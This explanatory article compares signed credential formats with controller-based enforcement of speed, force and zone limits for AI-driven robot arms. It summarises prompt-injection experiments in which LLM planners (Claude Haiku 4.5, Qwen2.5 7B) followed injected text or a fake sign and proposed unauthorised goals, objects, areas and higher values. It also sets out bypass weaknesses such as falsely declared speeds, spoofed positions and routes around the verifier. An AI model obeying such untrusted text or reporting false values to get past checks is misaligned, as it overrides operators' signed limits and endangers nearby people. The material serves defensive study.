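# Physical Safety Limits for AI-Controlled Robots: Signed Credentials and Controller Enforcement

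## What is the difference between a signed limit and an enforced limit?

A physical limit is a numeric bound on a robot's motion or contact, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or a permitted workspace. When a neural network steers the robot, engineers can apply the limit in two ways. They can write it into a credential, a digitally signed record of who may do what, and have software check that record before the robot accepts an action. Or they can build it into equipment that monitors the robot's motion and slows, redirects or stops the robot. Industrial robots have long relied on the second method. Most credential formats that contain physical limits are 2026 proposals from individuals or small companies.

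Suppose a robot arm at a packing station is allowed to move at up to 0.5 m/s, press with up to 45 N (about the weight of a 4.6 kg object) and work only in zone A. These figures come from the sample code for *HDP-P*, a credential format that the company Helixar proposed in March 2026. A worker tells the arm to pick up the box on the left.

### From the instruction to the motors

The instruction goes first to a learned policy, a neural network that turns observations and instructions into robot commands. This arm's policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a language instruction as input. Developers make a VLA model by further training a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works in the field and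 found that most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

A network of that size usually runs too slowly to compute each motor command separately. It therefore produces an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, in one call. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write the chunk as

A_t = [a_t, a_(t+1), …, a_(t+H−1)]

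where t counts the controller's timesteps and H is the number of actions in the chunk. The robot carries out the first s of these actions, often about half of H, and then switches to a chunk that the model has computed from newer images. If someone slides the box aside in the meantime, the arm keeps heading for the old spot until the next chunk arrives. A longer run of actions gives more consistent motion and a slower reaction.

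The actions are often positions or small displacements, so software has to derive the speed from them. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) describes a UR3 industrial arm whose policy supplies 25 actions per second, so each action covers 40 milliseconds. A limit of 0.5 m/s allows the gripper to travel 20 mm in that time. An action that moves it 30 mm implies an average speed of 0.75 m/s, which exceeds the limit. The arm's controller runs at 125 Hz, so intermediate software splits each action into five even steps before passing them on.

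The steps then reach the motion controller, which runs a control loop. In each cycle, sensors measure the joints, software compares the measurement with the target, and the motors receive a correction. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes two such loops on a Franka FR3 arm, one inside the other. The outer loop takes a new target from the policy 50 times a second. The inner loop computes motor torques 1,000 times a second:

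τ = K_p(q_des − q) − K_d q̇ + τ_ff

Here q_des is the target joint positions, while q and q̇ are the current joint positions and velocities. K_p sets how stiffly the arm pulls towards the target, K_d damps the motion, and τ_ff is a feedforward torque that the controller adds regardless of the position error. The software clamps the result to the arm's torque limits before commanding the motors.

This formula also explains why it is harder to check a command against the 45 N limit than against the speed limit. When the gripper meets the side of the box, the measured position stops changing while the target moves on, so the gap between them widens and the torque rises. If the controller behaves at the gripper like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre, a target 45 mm beyond the surface produces a steady push of 45 N. The same target in free air produces almost no contact force, because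 the arm can reach it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls this the action-consequence gap, meaning that one command can have different physical results in different states and so can't be judged without knowing the state.

Robot manufacturers also set their own limits along this path. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* requires commanded joint positions, speeds, accelerations and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to stay within given ranges. Those ranges are set for the model of arm rather than the task, so somebody has to add the packing station's 0.5 m/s limit.

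### Why engineers cannot inspect a learned policy line by line

In a conventional program, an engineer can find the line that caps the speed, read it and test it at the boundary. A VLA model has no such line because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together, none of which alone represents a speed limit of 0.5 m/s.

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review, treats the policy as a black box and writes it as

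a_t ~ π_θ(· | o_≤t, g)

Given the observations o up to time t and a goal g, the network with parameters θ defines a probability distribution over actions, and the robot samples its next action from that distribution. Or writes that "model likelihood is not a safety certificate". A high probability reflects what the network learned in training, but it does not establish that the action suits the scene in front of the camera.

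Many current models literally use a random draw to produce actions. The policies that Black and colleagues study start each chunk of actions with random noise, which the network converts into actions over several steps. Black and colleagues give an example of two successive chunks in which the first follows a path above an obstacle and the second a path below it. Testing reduces the uncertainty, but only for scenes like those tested. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

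Some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen from October and November 2026, are general models that control robot arms by writing and running code. Some teams combine this approach with a VLA model. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated housework competition, sends 14 tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and uses a fine-tuned VLA model as its learned policy. An engineer can read a generated program if there is time before it runs. But the network that wrote it is still as opaque as a VLA model, so a dependable speed limit has to come from outside the network.

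### What a digital signature proves

Suppose the manager of the packing station wants to put the three limits on record. A digital signature scheme gives the manager two matching keys, a secret key that the manager keeps and a public key that anyone may have. A signing algorithm takes the record and the secret key and returns a short string, the signature. A verification algorithm takes the record, the signature and the public key, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

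If someone changes 45 N to 450 N after the manager has signed, verification returns 0. An attacker without the secret key has no practical way to make a valid signature for the altered record. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for signing robot missions, also requires that the same record always turn into the same string of bytes. Otherwise, two programs that order the fields differently could disagree about whether a genuine signature is valid.

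A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved these numbers and that they have not changed since. The numbers may still not be sensible. If a manager types 450 by mistake and signs the record, the signature is valid. The signature also doesn't show who used the key, so a thief who copies it can approve anything the manager could.

Permission is usually temporary, but a signature does not expire on its own, so the manager can add an expiry time to the record. The verifier is the software that checks a credential's signature, expiry and limits before the robot accepts an action. It compares the expiry time with a clock. For HDP, the general protocol that HDP-P extends to robots, Helixar Labs originally told implementers to reject expired credentials and recommended a lifetime of at most 24 hours.

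Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires, perhaps because a technician needs to work in zone A this afternoon. It is harder to arrange than expiry because the credential contains its expiry time, while the verifier must be told separately about a withdrawal made after the manager has signed. Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), the specification of the robot format, recommends that software poll or subscribe to an address where the issuer announces withdrawals. A verifier that polls once a minute may keep accepting a withdrawn credential for nearly a minute. The specification lists suitable polling intervals as an open question, but calls for a fresh check immediately before any action that people could not practically undo.

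Sooner or later, a dropped network or a missing key will prevent the verifier from completing a required check. A system that fails closed then refuses the action. Helixar Labs specifies this behaviour for HDP-P. A failed verification leads to rejection, and an authorisation that times out leads to a safe stop. A system that fails open would keep the packing station running even though the check had not been completed.

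Refusal is simplest when the arm is still, because during a lift the software also needs a safe way to end the motion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching something.

### Four places to check the limit

The command to pick up the box passes several points at which software or hardware could apply the 0.5 m/s limit.

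A credential verifier checks a request against a signed credential before the arm moves, then approves or blocks it. HDP-P places the verifier at the planning level, outside the fast control loop. In the HDP-P sample code, the request consists of the words "pick box from left", a force of 5 N and a speed of 0.2 m/s. These are declared values, meaning that the requester reports them to the verifier. In Helixar's *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo*, the AI model that plans the action also generates the zone, force and speed that the verifier compares with the credential.

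Engineers can install a runtime shield, also called a safety filter, between the policy and the motion controller. It reads each command along with an estimate of the robot's current state, and alters the command as little as needed to keep the robot inside a modelled safe set. This can be expressed as a projection, in which the shield selects the action closest to the policy's proposal from all those that satisfy the constraints. For the 30 mm displacement above, a simple shield could pass on 20 mm in the same direction. A shield can enforce only limits that engineers have put into mathematical form, and its result depends on the quality of the state estimate.

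A Simplex monitor checks whether a simple, trusted fallback controller could still bring the robot arm from its current state to a safe one. As long as it could, the learned policy stays in control and the monitor doesn't change its individual commands. Before recovery becomes impossible, the monitor switches control to the fallback controller, which might brake the arm along its current path and hold it there.

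The safety-rated controller is the part of the robot's control system that engineers build and assess under functional-safety standards, which govern how reliably protective equipment must work. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names IEC 61508 and the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218 as the core of this tradition. The controller reads sensor measurements while the robot moves and can stop the machine when one of them breaches a limit. It needs no information about the box, the worker's instruction or the policy. The arm in Motoman's *Collaborative Robot with Hand-Guided Teaching*, a commercial example of protection based on measurement, constantly monitors force so that it can react quickly to contact.

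### Permission and motion

A credential records what a robot is permitted to do, while a controller acts on the robot's motion. Chepuri and Srivastava formalise this difference by defining a set of authorised actions and a separate safety test. The set Π_M(s, t) contains the actions that a signed mission M authorises in state s at time t. The test S(s, a) equals 1 when action a is safe in state s under the chosen safety model. An action is authorised if it is in Π_M(s, t) and safe if S(s, a) = 1, and neither implies the other.

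In the paper's example, a hospital robot is ordered to deliver medicine to Station 101. It follows a printed notice to Station 103 instead, without touching anyone or exceeding any speed limit. The trip is safe but unauthorised. At the packing station, an authorised movement can be unsafe, as when the arm moves at 0.4 m/s inside zone A, within every limit the manager signed, towards a hand that has just reached for the same box.

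Designers disagree about whether a record of permission should control access. HDP-P uses its credential to decide, before each action, whether to allow it. The protocol it builds on has moved away from that use. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), an Internet-Draft that is still work in progress, describes the scope in a credential as "a signed record of the authorization event, not a grant". The October revision forbids services from allowing or refusing an action based on such a record. It also removes the earlier expiry and revocation checks and leaves the record for auditors to read afterwards.

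At the packing station, the manager's credential and the safety-rated controller's settings can both contain the 0.5 m/s limit, but the signature does not link them. If the manager signs a new credential for 0.3 m/s, the controller will still allow 0.5 m/s until someone changes its settings or connects it to a system that can change them.

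## How does a credential state and check a physical limit?

HDP-P and the Ratify protocol, a credential format from the company Identities AI, both store each physical limit as a named value that the verifier compares with a value in the request. HDP-P has fields for force and speed and refers to zones by name. Ratify can limit speed and define a zone on a map, but it has no field for force.

### HDP-P field by field

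Helixar calls its credential an Embodied Delegation Token. The sample code for the HDP robot package fills in a token with the packing station's limits. The package's documentation lists what the PreExecutionGuard component checks before it lets a command through to the motors.

| Field | Sample value | Check on the package's list |
|---|---|---|
| `max_force_n` | 45 | Requested force must not exceed it |
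| `max_velocity_ms` | 0.5 | Requested speed must not exceed it |
| `workspace_scope` | zone_A | None |
| `excluded_zones` | Empty list | Target zone must not be on it |
| `permitted_actions` | pick, place, move | None |
| `max_class` | 1 | Irreversibility class must not exceed it |
| `class3_prohibited` | True | Action must not be Class 3 |
| `policy_hash` | Placeholder text | None |

The force and speed checks are simple comparisons, and the sample request passes both. Each limit is one number for the whole request, so the credential cannot allow 45 N against a box but less against a hand.

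The signature covers only a zone's name, such as "zone_A". The zone's boundary is stored somewhere else, perhaps on a site map. If someone redraws that map, the credential remains valid but covers a different area. The package's list also contains no check that the arm stays inside its permitted workspace. It does contain a check for forbidden zones, but the sample lists no forbidden zones, so that check can't block anything.

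The irreversibility class describes how hard an action is to undo. Reading a sensor is Class 0 and an ordinary pick-and-place is Class 1. Class 2 covers actions that people can't normally reverse, such as gluing two parts together, and Class 3 covers those that are also harmful, such as crushing something. Under the *HDP-P* specification, the software that plans the task must choose the class based on the real workspace, not a simulation. A Class 2 action needs confirmation from one person, and a Class 3 action from two. The packing station's ceiling of Class 1 already rules out both.

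The policy hash is a fingerprint of the learned policy, computed from the network's parameters with the SHA-256 algorithm. Changing even one parameter gives a different hash, so the verifier can detect a swapped or retrained model by comparing the signed hash with the hash of the running policy. The specification requires both this comparison and a check that the action falls within the permitted scope. Neither check appears on the package's list, so a developer who wants to use the package and follow the specification first needs to find out whether the code performs them.

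The specification and the package also use different field names. The specification's example, for a UR10e arm in an assembly cell, sets `force_limit_n` to 50, while the package's sample uses `max_force_n`. Anyone writing a separate verifier would need to know which name appears in the signed record.

Helixar's online demo checks the signature, the Class 3 ban, the class ceiling, the excluded zones, the force and the speed, in that order, but the package's documentation puts the class ceiling before the ban. A request has to pass every check, so the order affects only the reason the software gives for a refusal.

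The order of the checks affects what the demo can show. In its simulated attack, injected text makes the planning model request 50 N and 2.0 m/s in a zone called "human-workspace". The demo's credential allows 35 N and 0.4 m/s. Helixar treats all three requested values as signs of a Class 3 action, so the guard rejects the request under the Class 3 ban without comparing the force and speed with the credential's limits. An attack at 0.5 m/s in a permitted zone, classified as ordinary pick-and-place, would have tested the speed limit.

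### Speed and position in Ratify

A Ratify credential lists its issuer, recipient, permissions, constraints, and times of issue and expiry. The permissions are fixed names such as `robot:move` and `physical:manipulate`. Identities AI's *Ratify Protocol* (2026), the documentation for the Go-language version, requires two signatures on each credential. One uses the common Ed25519 algorithm, and the other uses ML-DSA-65, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The verifier accepts the credential only if both signatures are valid.

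The robot's software also has to prove that it holds the recipient's secret key, so that a copied credential can't be used without the key. The verifier sends the software 32 random bytes, and the software signs them together with the current time. The verifier rejects an answer more than five minutes old.

The verifier then evaluates the constraints. The Go code has seven built-in types, which cover position (three types), time of day, speed, payment amount and frequency of use. Ratify Protocol's *ratify-protocol*, the version in the Rust language, handles the speed limit, `max_speed_mps`, in a few lines. The application that calls the verifier supplies a set of values called the context, which may include a current speed v. The code compares v with the signed limit v_max:

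- If v is missing, it returns an error that begins with "constraint_unverifiable".
- If v > v_max, it returns an error that gives both speeds.
- If v ≤ v_max, it moves on to the next constraint.

The comparison has no tolerance. A speed of 0.501 m/s fails against a limit of 0.5 m/s, and because the error message rounds to two decimals, it reports that 0.50 exceeds 0.50. A negative speed passes, and so does NaN, the value that floating-point arithmetic gives for an undefined result such as 0/0, because any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. An application should therefore reject such values before it calls the verifier. It also has to obtain the speed itself, since the verifier has no sensor.

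The three position constraints use latitude and longitude:

- **`geo_circle`** contains a centre and a radius. The code computes the distance from the centre to the robot's reported position and refuses if it is greater than the radius.
- **`geo_polygon`** contains at least three corner points. The code follows a line outwards from the reported position and counts how many edges it crosses. An odd number means that the position is inside.
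- **`geo_bbox`** contains minimum and maximum latitudes and longitudes, and optionally a lowest and highest altitude. If the credential limits altitude and the context has none, the code refuses.

For the circle, the code uses the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points on a sphere:

d = 2R · arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2))

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the Earth's radius, which the code sets to 6,371 km.

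These constraints suit vehicles, drones and mobile robots better than a fixed arm. The documentation's example polygon, for a warehouse, measures about 110 by 175 metres. Boundaries are given in latitude and longitude, where a metre is roughly 0.000009 degrees of latitude, but the controller of the packing station's arm measures positions from the arm's base, so somebody would have to convert between the two systems. The context also holds only one position, so the check can't establish that both the gripper and the elbow are inside the zone. Unlike HDP-P, however, Ratify's signature covers the boundary itself.

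Ratify has no built-in constraint type for the packing station's 45 N limit. Developers can register code for additional types, which could include force. But when the Go version writes a type it doesn't recognise into the signed record, it includes only the type's name and leaves out any numbers, so the signature would cover the fact that a force limit exists but not its value of 45 N.

Refusing requests with missing values can also surprise developers. Identities AI's *Physical AI*, a guide for robots and vehicles, has sample code that uses the verifier to check for permission to operate a robot but supplies no speed or position. The code works if the credential has no physical limits. Once the site adds a speed limit, the verifier refuses every request from that code until the developer supplies a speed.

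After one full verification, Ratify also lets the verifier issue a session token that replaces the chain of credentials in later requests. For those requests, Identities AI lists checks of the token, its expiry and a newly signed challenge. The list doesn't include the constraints, so an application that relies on the speed limit should check it separately each time.

### Documentation and code that disagree

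Ratify's *Constraints*, a page of the protocol's online documentation, lists a different set of limits, in three families: geographic, temporal and version. None of them limits speed, and the page calls the selection intentionally narrow. The version family restricts which software release a robot may run, but the released Go and Rust code has no built-in type for this. The type for time limits is called `temporal` in the documentation and `time_window` in the code.

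These differences affect anyone who writes a credential from the documentation. Both versions of the code reject a constraint type they don't recognise unless the application has registered its own code for it. A credential with a `temporal` limit would therefore fail verification.

Identities AI's *Specification* names SPEC.md, a file in the project's code repository, as the authority on the format, but its summary of that file also lists only the geographic, temporal and version families. Comments in the code refer to a section of SPEC.md that covers the built-in types, including speed. The web pages and the comments also use different section numbers for SPEC.md, which suggests that the web pages describe an older or planned version. The code determines how software in use today behaves, and it includes a speed limit.

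### How limits accumulate through delegation

The person who sets a site's limits often doesn't run the robot. Delegation lets someone who has received a permission pass on all or part of it by signing another credential. The robot's software then presents the whole chain of credentials, which Ratify limits to three.

Suppose the site manager signs a credential that lets an operator move the arm at up to 0.8 m/s. The operator delegates this permission to the arm's planning software, but limits it to 0.5 m/s because the shift includes new staff. The planning software then requests a move at 0.6 m/s.

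The verifier checks the signatures on both credentials and confirms that the operator who received the manager's credential also issued the other one. It finds the permissions that appear in both, then evaluates every constraint in each. The requested 0.6 m/s is within the manager's limit of 0.8 m/s but above the operator's limit of 0.5 m/s, so the verifier refuses the request.

Because a request has to satisfy all the limits at once, the lowest one decides:

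v_max = min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5 m/s

Zones combine in a similar way. If the manager permits one area and the operator another, the robot may work only where the two overlap.

The operator can't use this mechanism to loosen the manager's limit because, according to Ratify's documentation, constraints "only accumulate". If the operator signs a credential for 1.0 m/s, the verifier still checks each request against the manager's limit of 0.8 m/s, so a request for 0.9 m/s fails. If the operator leaves out the speed limit, 0.8 m/s still applies.

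The protection works only if the chain includes the manager's credential. Otherwise, an operator could start a new chain with their own credential and set any speed limit in it. The application must therefore accept only chains that begin with the manager's key.

HDP-P is less flexible here. Its credential can state whether the recipient may delegate to other robots, how many times, and to which ones. But the underlying protocol doesn't let a recipient lower a numeric limit, as Dalugoda acknowledges in the October draft. An operator who wants to pass on a limit of 0.5 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s has to ask the original issuer for a new credential. Dalugoda plans to add limits at each delegation step in a future version.

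### Formats with few or no physical numbers

Many credential formats for AI agents do not include physical limits because their designers had other risks in mind. The Internet-Draft *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a credential for software that makes bookings and payments and calls online services. The draft defines three recommended constraints: a maximum transaction value, a list of permitted internet domains and a maximum number of actions in a given period.

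A developer could still use it for a speed limit. The draft allows new constraint names, and a verifier must refuse a credential with an unfamiliar constraint unless the issuer has marked that constraint as optional. The draft also has a stricter mechanism called grants, in which each constraint requires an exact text, a text from a list or a number within a range. The range accepts only whole numbers, so a limit of 0.5 m/s would have to be written as 500 mm/s, and a request for 600 mm/s would then fail. A zone could be written as an exact text, but the signature would again cover only the zone's name and not its boundary.

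Kroehl also handles delegation differently from Ratify. Its verifier compares the limits in each credential with those in the credential above it, and rejects the whole chain if the lower credential's limits are wider. With the speed limit added as an upper bound, an operator who was granted 0.8 m/s but signed a credential for 1.0 m/s would make that credential unusable, even for a request at 0.3 m/s. Ratify would accept that request. Kroehl's rule exposes the operator's mistake on the first request, whereas under Ratify it may go unnoticed until someone requests more than 0.8 m/s.

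Robots that run ROS 2, widely used software for building robots, can already use signed permissions. Programs in ROS 2, called nodes, exchange messages on named channels called topics. The messages usually travel over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), for which the standards body OMG has published a security specification. According to the ROS 2 design documents, each participant needs two signed files. A governance file sets out how to secure the network, and a permissions file lists what the participant may do, such as reading from or writing to particular topics. In the ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls*, the permissions restrict two nodes to one topic, "chatter".

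These permissions don't restrict the numbers in a message. According to an issue report from OMG (2018), the rules match topics, partitions and data tags. Partitions divide a topic's traffic into groups, and data tags are labels that developers attach to a sender or receiver. Another report, by Pardo-Castellote of the DDS vendor RTI, notes that the standard permission files can't separate different objects within a topic. In his example, cars publish their positions on one topic, and the files can't restrict a participant to the position of its own car. Rules that can't distinguish between cars can't cap a car's speed either. At the packing station, a node with permission to publish speed commands could send 0.2 m/s or 2.0 m/s.

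DDS permissions still reduce the number of programs that can command the arm. A compromised camera node can't send the arm any speed command if it lacks permission to write to the command topic. To limit the speed, developers would have to add a check in the program that receives the commands, or write a custom security plugin.

### Implementations, tests and users

DDS Security has by far the strongest record of implementation. OMG's *DDS SECURITY* (2024) lists formal versions from 2016, 2018 and June 2024. OpenDDS's *DDS Security* documents that open-source project's support for the standard. RTI sells a separate implementation, and its manual, *Security Plugins*, has a chapter on differences from the standard, so a site that mixes vendors should test its permission files with each vendor's implementation.

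The Agent Authorization Envelope has 26 public test cases, each with an input, the expected decision and a fingerprint of the steps that lead to it. Kroehl reports that a second, separately written implementation reproduced every decision and fingerprint. The tests cover grants, including the whole-number range that could hold a speed limit. They don't cover delegation, so they don't show that two verifiers would agree on whether an operator's limit is narrower than a manager's. Kroehl also writes that the format comes from a system in operation since March 2026, though the draft doesn't connect that system with robots.

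Ratify has versions in Go, TypeScript, Python and Rust, and Identities AI reports that all four pass the same 59 test cases. That is good evidence that a credential signed in one language will verify in another. However, the company wrote all four versions, so it could have made the same mistake in each. In May 2026, the public index of Go packages listed no other package that used Ratify, although the index doesn't cover private software. An outside security audit was still only planned, as were the C and C++ versions that many robot controllers would need.

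HDP-P is at an earlier stage. Helixar offers its guard in TypeScript and Python, both at version 0.1.1, and neither package's documentation names a user. Helixar's *When AI Agents Control Physical Systems* (2026) describes the demo's actuator as simulated, so the demo doesn't show the guard working with a physical arm. The guard's future is uncertain because the October draft of the underlying protocol forbids this kind of use. Dalugoda credits the change to a reviewer, Alan Karp, who argued that a second system able to refuse actions gives attackers another target and can cause failures that the main access control wasn't designed to handle. Helixar is removing the checks before an action from its TypeScript code for the underlying protocol.

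## What does checking a signed limit catch, and what does it miss?

Checking a signed credential catches requests that go beyond what someone approved, even if they are harmless. But the verifier checks only the request, so it misses false numbers and anything that goes wrong once the robot is moving. The most direct evidence of what such a check can catch comes from AuthGuard-R, the mission-signing system that Chepuri and Srivastava described in September 2026.

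### How AuthGuard-R checks a mission

AuthGuard-R treats the language model that plans the robot's actions as untrusted. The model may propose any action, but it can't change what the operator signed.

The operator describes the job in ordinary words. Software turns the description into a structured mission and shows it to the operator, who confirms and signs it. The signed mission token names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects and regions, along with numeric limits and an expiry time. It can also contain state guards, conditions that must hold before an action. For example, the battery may have to be low before the robot returns to base. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents an attacker from presenting a finished mission as a new one.

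Planners express actions in different ways, such as program code or free text. A component called the normaliser converts each proposed action into one format, with fields for the action, object, destination and numeric parameters. If a protected field is missing or ambiguous, the system refuses the action or asks the operator.

The normaliser also labels each value with its source. If the planner takes a destination from a sign in the camera image, the value is labelled "camera". Camera data can be used to report that a door is closed, but it is not authorised to change the destination, however official the sign looks.

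Each action then has to pass two gates:

Exec(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) ∧ G_S(s, a)

The authorisation gate G_A compares action a with the signed mission, given the state s and time t. The safety gate G_S checks whether the action is physically safe in that state. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the robot acts only if the action passes both gates.

### Why a safe delivery can still be wrong

The hospital robot that follows a notice to Station 103 instead of Station 101 shows why the system needs both gates. A speed check compares the robot's speed with a maximum, and a collision check compares its path with the positions of obstacles. Neither check uses the operator's chosen destination. If both corridors are clear, the trip to Station 103 passes the same checks as the trip to Station 101, and a lower speed limit or a better obstacle sensor would not catch the wrong destination.

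The authorisation gate compares "103" with the signed "101" and refuses. If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103, which the gate will accept. Chepuri and Srivastava plan to include such genuine updates in their full benchmark, because a system that refused every change would stop the attack but also the hospital's normal work.

A misleading label at the packing station might also cause the arm to pick up the wrong box while moving slowly, gently and inside zone A. The sample HDP-P credential would not prevent this because it permits picking in general and doesn't name a box.

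### What the experiment found

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions by hand, choosing ones their safety gate would accept, so that gate alone let all eleven through. With both gates in place, the system refused all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions.

The next experiment used two small language models as planners, the commercial Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-source Qwen2.5 7B. Each planner received a task along with injected text meant to change one aspect of the mission. The text came from an untrusted channel, such as an audio transcript or a printed note. It followed fixed templates in half of the trials, and in the other half a second model rewrote it after seeing the planner's response.

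The table combines both methods and counts the trials in which the planner proposed an unauthorised action.

| Type of change | Claude Haiku 4.5 (of 20) | Qwen2.5 7B (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Different goal | 1 | 16 |
| Different object | 17 | 12 |
| Larger area | 0 | 18 |
| Higher numeric value | 3 | 20 |
| Untrusted text treated as an order | 2 | 20 |
| Extra tool or sensor | 0 | 0 |
| All types (of 120) | 23 | 86 |

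Across the 240 trials, the planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the authorisation gate rejected all of them. Chepuri and Srivastava do not count the other 131 trials as successes for the gate, because the planners proposed nothing unauthorised in them.

The row for higher numeric values is the most relevant to physical limits. The planners exceeded a signed value in 23 of 40 trials. This category covers duration and amount of data as well as speed and force, so some of those 23 trials may not have involved motion.

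The difference between the two planners supports keeping the check outside the model. With the fixed templates, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected text in 18% of trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 83%. A site that relied on the planner to refuse could lose most of its protection by switching models. The gate compares fields the same way whichever model proposed the action.

Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work. Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary. They checked symbolic actions and have not yet connected the gate to a full simulator or a robot running ROS 2. Their planned future work includes long plans, replanning after the surroundings change, motor feedback and realistic safety mechanisms. They also have not yet repeated earlier attack and defence studies at full scale.

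### Declared and measured values

A destination is easy to check because the request includes it directly, but a speed is harder because the requested value describes a movement that hasn't happened yet.

The HDP guard approves the sample request because its declared speed of 0.2 m/s is below the limit of 0.5 m/s. If the learned policy then moves the gripper 30 mm in one 40-millisecond action, the arm travels at 0.75 m/s. This can happen without an attacker if the planner's speed estimate never reaches the network controlling the movement.

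Position limits have the same weakness. According to Ratify's documentation, the robot's software supplies the location and the verifier accepts it as true "by design". A robot outside the warehouse can pass the check by reporting coordinates inside it. The documentation leaves this problem to other parts of the system and suggests several ways to support the reported location.

One is hardware attestation. A trusted platform module (TPM), a type of security chip, can sign a statement about the software running on a computer. A secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor, can serve a similar purpose. Either can help the verifier establish that a reading came from approved software on a known device, but neither can show that the reading is correct. If someone sends the robot a false satellite signal, for example, approved software will sign the wrong position.

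The verifier can also take readings from a source that the planner doesn't control. Ratify's documentation mentions a vehicle's CAN bus, the network that connects its electronic units. A speed reading from the drive system is better evidence than a speed from a language model. But the basic CAN standard does not authenticate senders, so a compromised unit on the network can send a false value.

A third suggestion is to compare the robot's claim with a fleet management system's records. This works only if the records are recent and precise. If the system updates them every ten seconds, a robot driving at 0.5 m/s can be 5 metres from its last recorded position.

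Measuring the arm's speed before it moves can't show whether the movement will be too fast, even with a perfect sensor. The arm is standing still, so the sensor correctly reports 0 m/s, which satisfies any speed limit. Measured speed is useful only if software keeps checking it while the arm moves.

Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that their proofs depend on correct measurements. If the localisation software places the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room. Similarly, if a bug makes the normaliser describe two different commands in the same way, the gate may approve one while the robot carries out the other.

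### After the check

Suppose picking up the box takes three seconds. A control loop that runs 1,000 times a second computes 3,000 torque commands in that time, and one credential check covers them all. Meanwhile, someone may reach into the workspace or the box may slip. The policy will also produce new action chunks that didn't exist when the verifier checked the credential.

An obvious remedy is to check more often. Ratify Protocol's *Delegate, Present, Verify* calls for a newly signed challenge at every interaction. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest verifying the mission's signature once, keeping the verified mission in protected memory, and comparing each later action with it. This avoids repeating the slower cryptographic work.

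A fresh signature doesn't make a declared speed more accurate. A compromised planner on the same computer may also be able to get its requests signed. If the application instead passes in a measured speed ten times a second, an arm moving at 0.75 m/s still travels 75 mm between checks. The verifier also can't stop the arm itself, so another part of the system has to do that when the verifier returns an error.

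A signed limit also applies only to commands that pass through the verifier. The AuthGuard-R proofs assume that an attacker can't bypass the verifier and send commands straight to the controller. A real robot may also accept commands from a handheld teaching device, a maintenance program or another computer on its network. If one of these can reach the motors directly, the credential's 0.5 m/s limit doesn't restrict its commands.

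A software crash can open such a route by accident. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a controller must not carry out the planner's raw output if the authorisation program stops. They recommend configuring ROS 2 so that every command passes through that program. DDS permissions could help by allowing only that program to publish on the command topic. These permissions wouldn't stop a technician from connecting a device directly to the controller. They also wouldn't stop an arm from sagging under a heavy load, because that movement doesn't come from a command.

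### Can 0.5 m/s and 45 N both hold?

The sample credential allows up to 0.5 m/s and 45 N, and the guard checks each value separately. But speed largely determines force in a collision, so the two limits can conflict even if every declared value is true.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, contains a simple collision model. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the model step by step and report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the specification's contact methods unchanged.

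The model treats the robot as a mass m_R that moves at speed v towards a resting body part of mass m_H. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the tissue. After contact, the spring compresses until the robot and the body part move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The model assumes that the spring has stored the difference:

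½ μ v² = F² / (2k), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here F is the greatest force in the spring, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two masses into one. Solving for the force gives

F = v √(μ k)

For a hand, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The specification lets engineers estimate the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload, including the tool. If the packing arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 1.4 kg, its effective mass is 11.4 kg. The reduced mass is then

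μ = (11.4 × 0.6) / (11.4 + 0.6) = 0.57 kg

and at 0.5 m/s the force is

F = 0.5 × √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 103 N

This is more than twice the 45 N in the credential. To keep the impact on a hand below 45 N, the arm would have to move at no more than about 0.22 m/s. If the credential's force limit means impact force, the credential is inconsistent, because it permits a speed at which the arm would exceed that limit. The guard would still approve a request for 0.5 m/s with a declared force of 5 N.

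If 45 N limits how hard the arm may press on a box, the two limits are compatible, but the sample doesn't include the kind of force. Anyone who signs such a limit should state whether it applies to gripping, steady pressure or impact.

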